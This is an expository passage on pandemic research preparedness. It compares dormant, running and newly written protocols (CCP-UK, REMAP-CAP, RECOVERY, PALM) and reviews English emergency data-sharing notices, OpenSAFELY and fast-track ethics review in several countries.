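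The activation trigger also involves a compromise between clarity and speed. Whitham and colleagues planned to activate ASAP when a pandemic was declared. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Adjuvant Steroids in Adults with Pandemic influenza* (2013), instead leaves the decision to NIHR, in discussion with the Department of Health and the investigators. A formal declaration is easy to recognise but may come late. The World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic only on 11 March 2020, almost eight weeks after researchers had activated CCP-UK. A funder can act earlier, but only if its officials are willing to divert hospital staff to a threat that may fade.

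### The WHO Blueprint and the PALM trial

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Health Organization (WHO) created the R&D Blueprint, a programme to prepare research on dangerous epidemic diseases. WHO member states welcomed it in May 2016. The Blueprint includes a list of priority diseases, research roadmaps, descriptions of the vaccines and drugs needed for each disease, and work on trial designs. In February 2018 the WHO added "Disease X" to the list, meaning a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect humans.

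Two Ebola outbreaks in Congo that year tested the new arrangements. The first, in the west of the country, was declared over 77 days after it was announced, and there were 54 cases. Doctors obtained permission to use experimental drugs, but no randomised trial of treatments began. On 1 August 2018 the government declared another outbreak, in the east, and on 20 November a trial called PALM enrolled its first patient.

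PALM randomly assigned patients to ZMapp, the antiviral remdesivir, or one of two newer antibody treatments, MAb114 and REGN-EB3. REGN-EB3 was added after the trial had begun. All patients also received supportive care. The trial avoided much of the earlier ethical dispute because its control group received ZMapp, an experimental drug. On 9 August 2019 the monitoring board recommended stopping ZMapp and remdesivir because interim results showed that patients on the other two drugs were more likely to survive.

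| Treatment | Deaths within 28 days | Mortality |
|---|---|---|
| ZMapp | 84 of 169 | 50% |
| Remdesivir | 93 of 175 | 53% |
| MAb114 | 61 of 174 | 35% |
| REGN-EB3 | 52 of 155 | 34% |

Of the ZMapp patients who enrolled while REGN-EB3 was also available, 51% died. By the formula used earlier, a trial needs about 170 patients per group to detect a fall in mortality from 50% to 35% with 80% power. PALM had roughly that many, whereas PREVAIL II, the West African trial of ZMapp, had about 36 per group.

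The results also support the case for randomisation. In PREVAIL II, 22% of the patients given ZMapp died. If researchers had given everyone in Congo MAb114 and compared them with those earlier patients, the drug would have looked harmful even though it saved lives. PALM had no group given supportive care alone, so it could not show exactly how much better the two antibodies were than that care, but its comparison between drugs was sound.

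The evidence on speed is more mixed. PALM started 111 days after the outbreak was declared, when fewer than 500 of the outbreak's eventual 3,470 cases had occurred, whereas PREVAIL II had started about a year into its epidemic. Better preparation was probably one reason, since researchers now had more drugs to test, experience from West Africa and a design that international experts had discussed. But PALM's organisers still had to complete the protocol and obtain approvals during the outbreak. A delay of 111 days would also have been too long for the outbreak in western DRC. PALM had time to succeed partly because the eastern outbreak lasted almost two years, amid armed conflict and attacks on treatment centres.

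### Objections, and what became of ASAP

Inactive studies were hard to maintain. Simpson and colleagues reported in 2019 that hospital research offices regularly tried to close the British studies, because their systems had no category for research that was approved but not recruiting. The researchers suggested calling such studies "in progress" and awaiting data collection. Another study, of how family doctors decide whom to send to hospital, relied on a patient record system that practices were gradually abandoning, so the team had to add another system.

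Idle studies are also hard to justify to a funder, who pays for years of upkeep and may never see a result. Local staff find them hard to justify too, and Lim found that hospitals gave ASAP less attention than trials with nearer deadlines. One remedy is to use the study between pandemics. The team studying family doctors' decisions ran its system in a few practices each winter, which kept the procedures working and produced data on seasonal influenza. A placebo-controlled trial reserved for a pandemic is harder to use this way without changing its purpose.

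The most serious objection was that planners might prepare for the wrong disease. All nine British studies were about influenza. In 2018 the research teams were asked to adapt them to other new infections, and by the spring of 2020 they had repurposed eight for COVID-19, including EAVE, a Scottish system of linked patient records. The ninth, a blood-testing study, relied on household visits by a national health survey, which had suspended them because of social distancing. This is good evidence that much of the preparation was transferable, but weaker evidence of success, because the count comes from the people who ran the studies and includes ASAP, which never enrolled a pandemic patient under its own protocol.

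ASAP became the dexamethasone arm of RECOVERY, the new British trial that compared several treatments with usual care. The registry lists ASAP as stopped because its objectives were "no longer viable". One likely reason is that ASAP could test only one drug, while doctors in March 2020 wanted answers about several, and separate trials would have competed for the same patients. RECOVERY also used no placebo, so its organisers did not need weeks to pack and distribute one. Simpson and colleagues report that RECOVERY enrolled its first patient within two weeks of the pandemic's declaration. If NIHR had activated ASAP on the day of the declaration, the timetable would have allowed it until 8 April to start, close to the peak of Britain's first wave.

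RECOVERY kept ASAP's drug and daily dose but treated patients for up to ten days and was much larger. Within 28 days, 22.9% of patients given dexamethasone had died, compared with 25.7% of those given usual care. A trial with ASAP's 1,100 patients per group would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting that difference in deaths, though ASAP's combined outcome might have given it somewhat better odds. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (2020) reports lower mortality among patients receiving oxygen or mechanical ventilation, but not among those who needed no help with breathing. ASAP would have enrolled patients from all these groups, and its planners had already warned that it would probably be too small to show whether the drug's effect differed between them.

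## Dormant, running and new protocols in the first months of COVID-19

Three large hospital studies of COVID-19 started with different levels of preparation. CCP-UK was a dormant protocol. REMAP-CAP was already enrolling patients with other kinds of pneumonia. RECOVERY was created in March 2020, but its investigators could use British hospitals that already had research staff.

| | CCP-UK | REMAP-CAP | RECOVERY |
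|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Approved but inactive protocol | Trial in progress, with a pandemic mode | New protocol, existing hospital network |
| Decision or first document | Activation, 17 January 2020 | Pandemic appendix, 31 January | First draft, 10 March |
| First COVID-19 patient | 6 February | 9 March | 19 March |
| Days between | 20 | 38 | 9 |
| First major finding | Who was dying in hospital (April) | Benefit from tocilizumab (autumn) | Benefit from dexamethasone (June) |

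The newest protocol took the least time to set up. That comparison is unfair to CCP-UK, which was ready before Britain had any patients to enrol, and probably to REMAP-CAP as well. The results of each approach depended at least as much on how many patients it could reach as on set-up time.

### CCP-UK: active before the first British case

In *ISARIC and COVID-19*, a set of slides about the CCP-UK study, Semple, Docherty and colleagues write that activating the study took one email to a deputy chief medical officer, one of the government's senior medical advisers. Britain confirmed its first two cases two weeks later, on 31 January. The researchers count these two people as the study's first participants, although the published analysis begins on 6 February. By 1 March the team had recruited 35 of the country's 39 known cases. A month later it had the records of 4,063 patients and samples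 from 471. The researchers also mention new administrative hurdles that delayed the work, even though the study had been approved in advance.

On 28 April the team posted an analysis of 16,749 patients in 166 hospitals, ten days after the last of them enrolled. Among those admitted at least two weeks earlier, 33% had died, 49% had gone home and 17% were still in hospital. *Features of 20 133 UK patients in hospital with covid-19* (Docherty, Harrison and colleagues, 2020), a larger version published on 22 May, covered 208 hospitals and 34% of all COVID-19 admissions in England, Scotland and Wales up to 19 April.

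In this version 26% of patients had died, 41% had gone home and 34% were still receiving care. Because some of those still in care could die, 26% was a minimum for the final death rate. Among patients with a known outcome, 39% had died. Age was by far the strongest predictor of death. After adjustment for sex and other illnesses, people aged 80 or over died at 11 times the rate of those under 50, and women died at 0.81 times the rate of men. Chronic heart, lung, kidney and liver disease were also associated with higher mortality, as was obesity, which early Chinese reports had not highlighted.

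The share of patients with no recorded long-term illness fell from 47% in the April version to 23% in the second. The number of such patients fell from 7,924 to 4,161 even though the sample had grown, which suggests that many people in the April count had unfinished forms. A reader of the April version could have concluded that about half of the patients admitted had previously been healthy.

Officials could see the results before either version appeared, on a secure website updated every 30 minutes at first and later twice a day. Its readers included the chief medical officers, the government's main scientific advisory group for emergencies (SAGE), and SAGE's specialist groups on respiratory viruses and epidemic modelling. The modellers also received data on individual patients. The team cleaned the data very little and treated early results as signals that needed checking. The team cites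 the expansion of intensive care as an example of a decision that drew on the study, and says the data underpinned RECOVERY. Because these examples come from the people who ran the study, they are better evidence that officials had the figures than that the figures changed their decisions.

CCP-UK was fast, but it still had the usual problems of an observational study. Staff could enrol fewer patients when hospitals were busiest, and many research nurses were ill or had returned to ordinary nursing. Docherty and colleagues suspected that they had enrolled too many of the sickest patients, but could not check until they had linked their data to national hospital records. Smoking status was available for only 14,184 of the 20,133 patients.

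### REMAP-CAP: a pneumonia trial with a pandemic mode

A platform trial is a randomised trial in which investigators can add or drop treatments under one lasting protocol. *The Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for Community-acquired Pneumonia (REMAP-CAP) study* (Angus, Berry and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that was enrolling patients in 52 intensive care units in 13 countries by January 2020. The trial groups treatments into "domains", such as antibiotics or steroids, and a patient can be in several at once. Its first four domains allowed 240 treatment combinations.

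REMAP-CAP's protocol contained an empty category for patients with a suspected or proven pandemic infection. After the trial's steering committee opened the category, each hospital would switch it on when cases appeared locally, in agreement with its regional coordinating centre. The switch was expected to take less than 24 hours, according to the *Pandemic Appendix to the Core Protocol* (2020). If wards overflowed, any part of a hospital that could support failing organs would count as intensive care. The committee would choose the main outcome and the frequency of analysis from a list of options, and publish its choices before the first analysis of pandemic patients.

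This design solved a problem that the hibernating British studies had, because staff used the forms and procedures every week on patients with ordinary pneumonia. But the pandemic mode was not fully prepared in advance. The first version of the appendix is dated 31 January 2020, several weeks after Chinese scientists had identified the virus. Hospitals whose ethics committees had not yet approved the appendix could start under the approval for the main protocol, but entirely new domains needed their own ethics approval and contracts. REMAP-CAP entered pandemic mode in February and enrolled its first COVID-19 patient on 9 March. Some of that gap was probably because there were few critically ill COVID-19 patients outside China at the time.

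In most trials, the chance of being assigned to each treatment stays fixed throughout. REMAP-CAP can use response-adaptive randomisation, in which those chances change as results come in. At first, patients are equally likely to receive each treatment. At each interim analysis, statisticians calculate the probability that each treatment is the best, and the trial then assigns more new patients to the treatments that look better. A comparison ends when a probability passes a threshold set in advance.

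Suppose, in an invented example, that 30 of 100 patients die with usual care and 22 of 100 with a new drug. If the statisticians started with no view about the drug, the probability that it reduces deaths is about

Φ(0.08 / √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.22 × 0.78/100)) ≈ Φ(1.30) ≈ 90%.

Under the simplest rule, nine of the next ten patients would get the drug, though trials usually shift the odds more gently. If the death rates stayed the same, the probability that the drug was superior to usual care would pass 99% with about 320 patients in each group. REMAP-CAP used 99% as its threshold for superiority.

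The method suits a new disease because investigators do not have to guess the size of a drug's effect before they start. It also means fewer participants receive the worse treatment. But later patients are more likely to get the favoured drug, so if care is improving at the same time, the drug can look better than it is. REMAP-CAP's statistical model therefore adjusts for the two-week period in which each patient enrolled.

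The trial's first COVID-19 comparison, which tested steroids, closed on 17 June, the day after RECOVERY announced its dexamethasone result and before reaching a threshold of its own. The trial's first clear success was tocilizumab, an arthritis drug that blocks the receptor for interleukin-6, a molecule involved in inflammation. Gordon, Mouncey and colleagues (2021), in *Interleukin-6 Receptor Antagonists in Critically Ill Patients with Covid-19*, counted how many of the first 21 days each patient spent alive and without machines or drugs to support the lungs or circulation. Patients who died in hospital received the worst score. The median was 10 days with tocilizumab and 0 with usual care.

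An interim analysis on 28 October estimated a 99.75% probability that tocilizumab was effective, with an odds ratio of 1.87 in favour of a better outcome. The odds ratio fell to 1.64 (95% credible interval 1.25 to 2.14) in the final analysis, which included 353 tocilizumab patients and 402 controls. Some decrease was to be expected, and Angus and colleagues had already advised readers to treat a large early effect as somewhat overstated.

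Sarilumab, a similar drug, also passed the threshold, although only 48 patients had received it. The model was built on the assumption that two drugs acting on the same receptor would probably have similar effects, so the tocilizumab results pulled the estimate for sarilumab towards the one for tocilizumab. This assumption is reasonable, but it means the sarilumab finding is not independent evidence.

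Although the trial was already running, it took more than six months to reach that answer after the first patient joined this domain on 19 April. Intensive care units treat only a minority of hospital patients, and by 19 November the trial had enrolled 2,046 severely ill people across all its parts. RECOVERY had enrolled more than five times as many by early June.

### RECOVERY: nine days from draft to first patient

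RECOVERY's investigators drafted the protocol on 10 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March, even though their drug trial faced more regulation than a study like CCP-UK. This is a counterexample to Docherty and colleagues' argument that such a study cannot be written, approved and opened after a pandemic has begun in time to guide care. It helped that the steroid arm came from ASAP, which had been prepared earlier, and that regulators reviewed the trial at emergency speed.

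They also made the trial very simple. Any adult in hospital with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 could join unless the doctor thought taking part would be risky. Staff filled in one short web form at the start and another when the patient went home, died or reached day 28. National records supplied more information on deaths and treatment. An early protocol compared usual care with lopinavir-ritonavir (an HIV treatment), interferon beta, low-dose steroids and hydroxychloroquine, according to *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap*. A later version replaced interferon with the antibiotic azithromycin. If a hospital lacked one of the drugs, or the drug was unsuitable for a patient, the computer chose among the others.

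The investigators could not calculate a sample size in March because nobody knew how many patients would die. Later, without seeing the results by treatment, the steering committee decided that the trial needed at least 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care. This would give it at least 90% power to detect a fall in mortality from 20% to 16%, even at a stricter significance level than usual. By 8 June, 176 hospital organisations had enrolled 11,320 patients across all treatments, or about 15% of COVID-19 patients in British hospitals.

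The team announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June, 98 days after the first draft, and the drug entered British practice the same day. Until then, many guidelines had advised against steroids, based on much the same weak evidence that had left the question open since 2009. The sickest patients benefited most. *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* reports that 29.3% of patients on mechanical ventilators died with the drug and 41.4% without it, or about one death prevented for every eight patients treated. For patients receiving oxygen but not ventilation, the risk of death was 0.82 times that with usual care (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.94). Among patients who needed no help with breathing, 17.8% died with the drug and 14% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it gave doctors good reason not to give these patients dexamethasone.

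The haste did not distort the main result. At the time of the announcement, the team had complete follow-up for 95% of patients, and the estimated rate of death with dexamethasone was 0.83 times the rate with usual care. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) reported the same ratio in the final publication. The ratio does depend on an adjustment for age. The dexamethasone group was by chance 1.1 years older on average, and the investigators decided to adjust for age only after noticing this. The unadjusted death rates imply a reduction of about 11% instead of 17%. The adjustment is sensible because age strongly affects survival, and the effect in ventilated patients is too large to depend on it.

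RECOVERY's simple design had other drawbacks. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* criticises the trial for lacking a placebo and a defined standard of care, and for grouping together patients on very different amounts of oxygen. The missing placebo matters less than it would in a trial of symptoms, because a doctor's expectations cannot easily change whether a patient is alive on day 28. The broad oxygen groups are a more practical limitation, because they leave doctors unsure exactly when to start treatment. The trial also collected no laboratory measurements, so it provided little evidence about how the drug worked.

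CCP-UK's data also made it more likely that RECOVERY's result applied to British hospital patients in general. Patients who join a trial are often healthier than those who do not, but mortality in RECOVERY's usual-care group was close to that in the much broader group that CCP-UK was following.

### Trials too small to give an answer

Researchers around the world started thousands of COVID-19 trials, but few trials identified an effective treatment for hospital patients. Some of the steroid trials show why. *Repurposed pharmacological agents for the potential treatment of COVID-19* describes CoDEX, a Brazilian trial that gave dexamethasone to 151 intensive care patients and standard care to 148. In the first 28 days, those on the drug averaged 6.6 days alive and off a ventilator, compared with 4.0 for those on standard care, but the trial found no significant difference in deaths. In a trial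 of another steroid, methylprednisolone, 37.1% of patients on the drug died, compared with 38.2% of the 199 patients on placebo.

Neither result contradicts RECOVERY. If CoDEX's patients had died at the same rates as RECOVERY's ventilated patients, CoDEX would have had about a 60% chance of detecting the difference in deaths between its groups. Detecting RECOVERY's overall difference in deaths with 80% power takes about 3,700 patients per group, more than twelve times CoDEX's total enrollment. Small trials can still contribute if researchers combine them, and a pooled analysis of five steroid studies also found that ventilated patients benefit. But doctors must then wait for several trials to finish, and the trials must have measured the same things.

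### Staff, priorities and documents

RECOVERY succeeded without a ready-made protocol, which suggests that staffed hospitals and a shared list of priorities mattered more than documents written in advance. NIHR designated some studies as urgent public health research, and its network of research staff worked on those first. This directed patients towards a few large studies instead of many small ones. CCP-UK also had urgent status, and 2,468 research nurses, administrators and medical students collected the data for its first published analysis.

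Evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. In April 2020 the National Institutes of Health announced ACTIV, a partnership of government agencies, drug companies and charities that wrote eleven shared protocols for testing COVID-19 treatments. It was still assembling its network of hospitals and clinics while it launched the trials, which had enrolled more than 23,000 patients at over 620 sites by May 2023. In *Overview of ACTIV trial-specific lessons learned*, Draghia-Akli, Read and Hughes (2024) conclude that using networks set up beforehand was probably the most important factor in running such protocols efficiently. This is a judgement by people close to the programme. The comparison with Britain is imperfect because most ACTIV trials used placebos and tested new drugs, which takes longer, but RECOVERY enrolled about half as many patients in under twelve weeks.

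The rival explanation is convincing for simple drug trials. RECOVERY opened about three weeks before the peak of Britain's first wave, and an even earlier start would have added few patients, as in the hypothetical epidemic described earlier. The explanation is weaker for CCP-UK. A later start would have missed the country's first patients, and in January 2020 COVID-19 was not yet enough of a national priority to get a new protocol through in nine days. A dormant protocol is most valuable in this early period, when officials do not yet know whether the threat is serious.

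### What hospitals did with the same form

Hospitals in different countries, with very different resources, started from the same CCP case form, so their data provide a rough test of how much a document can achieve without staff. *Optimising Clinical Epidemiology in Disease Outbreaks* (2024) examines how 42 research groups and health agencies used the form for 950,064 patients in 1,886 hospitals. The groups kept an average of 53% of the full form's 243 fields, and staff filled in each kept field for an average of 62% of patients.

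| Type of information | Average share of fields kept | Average share of patients with data |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient died or went home | 95% | 90% |
| Age, sex and other basic details | 79% | 92% |
| Existing illnesses | 78% | 79% |
| Signs and symptoms | 69% | 78% |
| Laboratory tests on admission | 51% | 37% |
| State of health on leaving hospital | 23% | 20% |

Completing the whole form took about half an hour per patient. At that rate, the 20,133 patients in CCP-UK's May publication would have taken some 10,000 hours. Britain, with dedicated research staff, kept 76% of the fields and collected data on more than 300,000 patients. South Africa had no such staff for its national study, so it sensibly cut the form to 21% of the fields, which gave it less detail but let it cover more than 490,000 patients in 627 hospitals.

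Some omissions were harmless. A hospital without dialysis machines does not need to answer questions about dialysis, and doctors do not order every laboratory test for every patient. But missing results can bias an analysis when they depend on how ill patients are. Staff recorded more laboratory data for severe cases, so an analysis that drops patients with missing results will describe a sicker group than the hospital's patients as a whole.

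Participation was also uneven. The database covers 82 countries, but the British and South African studies account for more than four-fifths of the patients, and 19 of the 42 groups each worked at a single site. The pooled results therefore describe mainly two health systems. Most groups had already decided what data to collect by 23 March 2020, when ISARIC released a shorter form for hospitals with few resources, two months after the full one.

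Researchers later debated the value of such observational studies in *Nature Medicine*, where Ricotta and colleagues called for reform before the next pandemic and ISARIC replied. Experience with the case form supports part of the call for reform. A common form was available within weeks of the outbreak, and thousands of hospitals used it or a version of it, so a lack of shared tools was not the main problem. But the form had more fields than most of them could complete, and only hospitals that volunteered took part. ISARIC's analysts now propose a short core that every hospital can complete, with separate modules for daily measurements and intensive care. That would make the data more consistent, but to make the participating hospitals representative, organisers would also have to choose them deliberately and pay for staff at those with no one to do the work.

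## Emergency data laws and fast ethics review from 2020

Research on identifiable patient records needs both a legal basis for the hospital or family doctor holding the records to disclose them and a favourable opinion from an ethics committee. In March 2020 the British government sped up the legal permission in England by using a power that ministers had held since 2002. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees ethics committees, sped up ethics review by reorganising how the committees worked.

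### What the COPI notices required

Doctors in England owe their patients a duty of confidentiality under common law, as well as duties under data protection law. *The Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002*, known as COPI, set out when they may depart from it. Regulation 3 allows health service staff, and public employees who monitor infectious diseases, to use confidential information to recognise trends, control outbreaks and check the safety of vaccines. Regulation 4 makes this lawful despite any duty of confidentiality. The health secretary can also require this use by written notice, and anyone who disobeys risks a civil penalty of up to £5,000.

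The health secretary used this power on 20 March 2020, nine days after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Notice under Regulation 3(4) of the Health Service Control of Patient Information* (2020) went to health service organisations, general practices, local authorities and the department's own agencies. Separate notices went to NHS Digital, which ran national data systems, and to NHS England. Recipients had to share any information needed for a "Covid-19 purpose" with anyone entitled to it under Regulation 3, and had to record what they processed.

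The long list of purposes included planning, staffing and issuing sick notes as well as research, and it was explicitly incomplete. If a purpose did not require identifying details, data holders still had to remove them where practical. They also had to restrict access to people working on that purpose. The government's page *Coronavirus (COVID-19): notification to organisations to share information* (2020) stated that they still had to comply with data protection law.

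Before the notice, a cautious hospital could refuse a request for data and feel safe, but afterwards refusing was riskier than sharing. A £5,000 penalty is small for a hospital, so the legal protection probably mattered more than the threat. NHS England's *Control of patient information (COPI) Notices* (2022) credits the notices with giving organisations the confidence to share data. It names three projects that benefited: a trial of breathing support, a national database of chest images, and COVID-19 work by UK Biobank, a long-term study of volunteers' health. It does not estimate how much time the notices saved.

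One weakness of the notices was that Regulation 3 concerns disease control and does not mention research. Medical research normally falls under Regulation 5, which requires approval from an ethics committee and then from the HRA. In spring 2020, many studies could plausibly count as disease control too. But by June 2022, NHS England's *COPI Notice Exit Guidance* (2022) warned that fewer and fewer research projects would meet the terms of Regulation 3.

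### Expiry and replacement

The first notice was due to expire on 30 September 2020, but ministers extended the notices four times. The general notices expired on 30 June 2022, after 27 months instead of the planned six.

This ended the obligation to share data, but some permissions to share it remained. Under the exit guidance, health service staff who were monitoring outbreaks or vaccine safety could often continue under Regulation 3 itself. Researchers had to find another legal basis, usually patients' consent or approval under Regulation 5. If they found none, they had to stop using the data and delete any that they didn't have to keep as an official record or for the public inquiry into the pandemic.

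OpenSAFELY, a platform that lets researchers analyse family doctors' records without removing them from the companies that store them, took longer to move to a permanent basis.

| Period | Legal basis | Permitted use of OpenSAFELY |
|---|---|---|
| Until June 2022 | General COPI notices | COVID-19 purposes |
| Autumn 2022 to June 2023 | A series of COPI notices for OpenSAFELY | COVID-19 purposes |
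| From July 2023 | COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020 | COVID-19 purposes, with a yearly review |
| June 2025 to March 2027 | OpenSAFELY pilot directions | Research and other approved uses for any disease |

The interim notices left little room for long-term planning. *Coronavirus (COVID-19): notice under Regulation 3(4)* (2022) is dated 29 September and ran for about a month. Its successor expired on 30 April 2023, and the next one, *Notice under Regulation 3(4) of the Health Service (Control of Patient Information)* (2023), is dated 2 May. The government wanted more time to discuss the change with family doctors. NHS England then told practices in *OpenSAFELY COVID-19 Service* (2023) that the service would move to the directions on 1 July and would respect patients' requests to their practice not to share their records.

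A COPI notice requires data holders to share information, while a direction requires NHS England to run a system for collecting or analysing it. The 2025 directions are the first on this list to reach beyond COVID-19. They cover research, health surveillance, and checks on the quality of care (Gray, 2025, *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025*). Projects for policy, planning or public health also need agreement from the health department, NHS England and a joint committee of two doctors' organisations. Researchers could therefore use OpenSAFELY to study a new disease without waiting for an emergency notice until the directions expire on 31 March 2027, unless the health secretary changes that date.

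### European and American rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. Article 9 has exceptions for public health and scientific research, but each must rest on EU or national law that includes safeguards. Because some of that law is national, countries can differ in what emergency research they allow. Britain kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU, and COPI works alongside it.

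In the United States, the federal privacy rule for health records lets an ethics or privacy board waive the need for patients' authorisation if it finds that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the research would be impracticable without the waiver and the data. The rule also permits disclosure to public health authorities. In April 2020 the government said it would not penalise hospitals' contractors for sharing data in good faith for public health purposes. Unlike the English notices, neither the waiver nor this promise requires a hospital to hand over its records.

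### Fast-track ethics review

The Health Research Authority opened a fast track for COVID-19 research in early March 2020 and had reviewed more than 300 applications by late June, according to its *Fast-track review service helps COVID-19 research deliver results quickly* (2020). Review speed varied by study.

| Type of application | Share of applications | Time to review |
|---|---|---|
| Studies the chief medical officer called urgent | About 10% | Under 24 hours |
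| Vaccines, treatments, diagnostics, immunity or prevalence | About 60% | Under 72 hours |
| Other COVID-19 research | About 30% | Within a week |

Full approval took seven days on average, which the HRA describes as a 90% reduction. That implies a normal wait of about ten weeks. Volunteer committee members joined special panels at short notice and met online, while staff advised researchers before they applied. The HRA also had spare capacity because applications for other research had fallen by 30%.

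Such speed was hard to sustain once other research resumed. The Health Research Authority (HRA) later restricted the fast track to studies that would produce results within a year on transmission, diagnostics, vaccines, and preventive or early treatments. Some of the improvement lasted. The HRA's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026) reports that ethics committees took 29 days to review commercially sponsored studies in 2025, against a target of 60.

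Britain also reviews a study centrally for all the NHS hospitals taking part. Each hospital then checks only whether it has the staff and facilities to do the work. This avoids the repeated local submissions that held up the Canadian study in the 2009 pandemic.

### Was faster review worse?

Some of the more detailed evidence comes from the Netherlands. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* (IJkema, Janssens and colleagues, 2021) compared 28 applications for COVID-19 studies with 443 ordinary applications from a similar period in 2019. The median time from a complete application to a decision fell from 98 days to 10.5. The committees' share of that time fell from 50 days to 8, which suggests researchers also answered questions much faster. Committees met online, sometimes at weekends, and accepted signatures and less important documents later.

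Of 21 committee representatives surveyed, 19 thought the quality of review was the same as usual, but only 13 said it was equally strict, and four said it was less strict. Most of the leniency seems to have concerned paperwork, since eight said they had weighed administrative matters differently and only one said so of ethical matters. The representatives were judging their own work, and nobody checked whether the approved protocols were sounder or safer. The committees rejected two of the 28 COVID-19 studies and none of the 443 ordinary ones. Two rejections are too few to show that review became stricter, but they suggest that the committees were not approving everything.

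*A Survey on Methodological Issues of Clinical Research Studies* (Milanese, Trerotoli and Vestri, 2022) covers 184 COVID-19 applications submitted in Italy between April and July 2020. It found that the choice of study population and the statistical analysis were crucial to whether a committee approved a study. This, too, suggests that committees kept examining the science.

The Dutch interviews point to a different problem: each committee judged its own applications without knowing what others had approved. Committee members worried about duplicated studies, and about patients giving a lot of blood because they had joined several studies. They also saw drug trials run short of participants as the first wave ended. Even when every committee reviews carefully, a country can end up with trials that are too small, because no single application reveals the problem. Faster review makes this more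 likely unless someone also sets priorities, as Britain did with its list of urgent studies.

### Pre-review in Africa

In March 2018 the World Health Organization and ALERRT, the African research network, held a workshop for 51 representatives of ethics committees from 29 countries. The participants first discussed "pre-approval" of standard outbreak protocols but objected to the term (Saxena, Horby and colleagues, *Ethics preparedness*, 2019). A standard protocol does not specify where the study will take place, what care patients there normally receive or what risks they face. The participants preferred "pre-review", in which a committee comments on the general plan before an outbreak and quickly reviews the final version during one.

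They also recommended that each country write an emergency procedure, with a standing subcommittee of trained volunteers and set criteria for activating it. Pre-review should save time because the committee already knows the aims, methods and consent forms, but at the time of the workshop nobody had established that it saved time.

Approval of a shared protocol can still take weeks when national committees have not seen it before. During the mpox emergency that began in 2024, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention planned a study of behaviour and mpox in ten countries. The organisers finished a master protocol and ten national versions within a month of setting up their emergency team. *Ethical approval processes for research during public health emergencies in Africa* (Fallah, Ilesanmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national committees then took between 21 and 76 days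 to give approval, with a median of about 38. Kenya also required a separate research permit, and Burundi required a statistical visa.

Some of the delay arose outside the committees. In Rwanda, which took longest, the committee gave its first comments within two weeks. The researchers presented the study on 7 December but did not resubmit it until 25 January, and approval followed 17 days later. The applications were also spread over almost nine months, from the first in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to the last in Sierra Leone, which is far longer than any single review took.

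In 2022, experimental vaccines reached Uganda 79 days after the government declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola. When the virus returned in 2025, the country already had the doses and a trial protocol, and a vaccine trial began in three days. The comparison supports preparing for outbreaks, but it cannot separate the effect of faster ethics review from the effect of having vaccines in the country.

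### An umbrella protocol for diagnostic tests

British health officials went further than pre-review with a protocol for evaluating diagnostic tests. The first version, approved in April 2021, covered rapid tests for COVID-19 (Blandford, Tunkel and colleagues, 2026, *An umbrella protocol for the clinical evaluation of diagnostics in infectious disease*). A broader version followed in September 2022, and the team has revised it several times since. The protocol has ethics approval for five years, applies to any infectious disease, and can remain inactive until an outbreak.

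The protocol divides each study's design into three parts. Some elements, such as data protection and insurance, are the same every time. Researchers choose others, such as the method of obtaining consent, from a list that the ethics committee has already approved. The remaining elements, such as the number of participants, are new each time, and members of a scientific advisory committee review them. The ethics committee does not see each study, but it must approve anything outside the original scope.

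Advance approval is easier to justify for a study of an experimental test than for a drug trial, because participants typically give a few extra swabs or other samples and doctors do not use the test's result to decide on treatment. The African workshop considered health research more broadly, and its attendees wanted more safeguards for high-risk studies than for low-risk ones.

A study of home tests for the Omicron variant shows how fast the British system could work. Reviewers approved the necessary amendment on 31 December 2021, and the study began recruiting on 11 January and enrolled 1,910 people in about three weeks. This was under the first version, which still required approval for such changes. Quick approval did not guarantee quick recruitment, however, and a later study of a flu test in care homes enrolled only 48 people in more than five months.

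Blandford and colleagues believe that the protocol greatly shortens set-up, but they do not compare set-up times with and without it. The largest evaluation they list, with nearly 87,000 participants, began five months before the first approval. If a manufacturer wants to use the results to seek regulatory approval, the regulator must still receive the study plan at least 60 days before the start. The team also met the same resistance from management systems and hospitals as the hibernating influenza studies did.

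### Emergency powers and public trust

Critics of emergency data powers argue that they reduce the public trust that later research needs. England had a dispute of this kind in 2021. In May, NHS Digital announced that it would copy coded records from general practices into a central database for planning and research, starting on 1 July. Patients who objected had only a few weeks to opt out. In June alone, more than a million people, about 2% of England's population, opted out of having their health data used for research and planning. The government delayed the plan, then postponed it indefinitely in July. It promised to first build a secure system for analysing the data and to let patients who opted out later have their data deleted.

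Opt-outs can make research less reliable as well as reduce the data available. If people who leave a database differ in age, health or ethnicity from those who stay, the remaining records no longer represent the population. But this episode is weak evidence against emergency powers, because the collection was meant to be permanent and did not depend on the COPI notices. Short notice and poor publicity may have alarmed people more than anything done in the pandemic.

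A later dispute is closer to the objection. In February 2026 the health secretary issued directions on using family doctors' data in research that patients had consented to (Gray, 2026, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*). The campaign group medConfidential (2026) argues that this breaks a promise to use data collected during the pandemic only for COVID-19, and that ministers can now reuse the records of everyone who has not opted out. The government says NHS England may share the data only with a patient's consent, according to Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025). If that condition holds, the claim about everyone's records is overstated. The complaint about the promise is stronger, because a patient's consent to one research project does not change what the government told doctors when it collected the data.

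Defenders of emergency access reply that transparency and expiry dates can protect trust. OpenSAFELY is good evidence for the claim about transparency. Its directions, quoted in Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, call for NHS England to publish the code behind each analysis, its purpose, the organisations involved and the approved results. Outsiders can therefore check how researchers used the data, although few patients are likely to do so.

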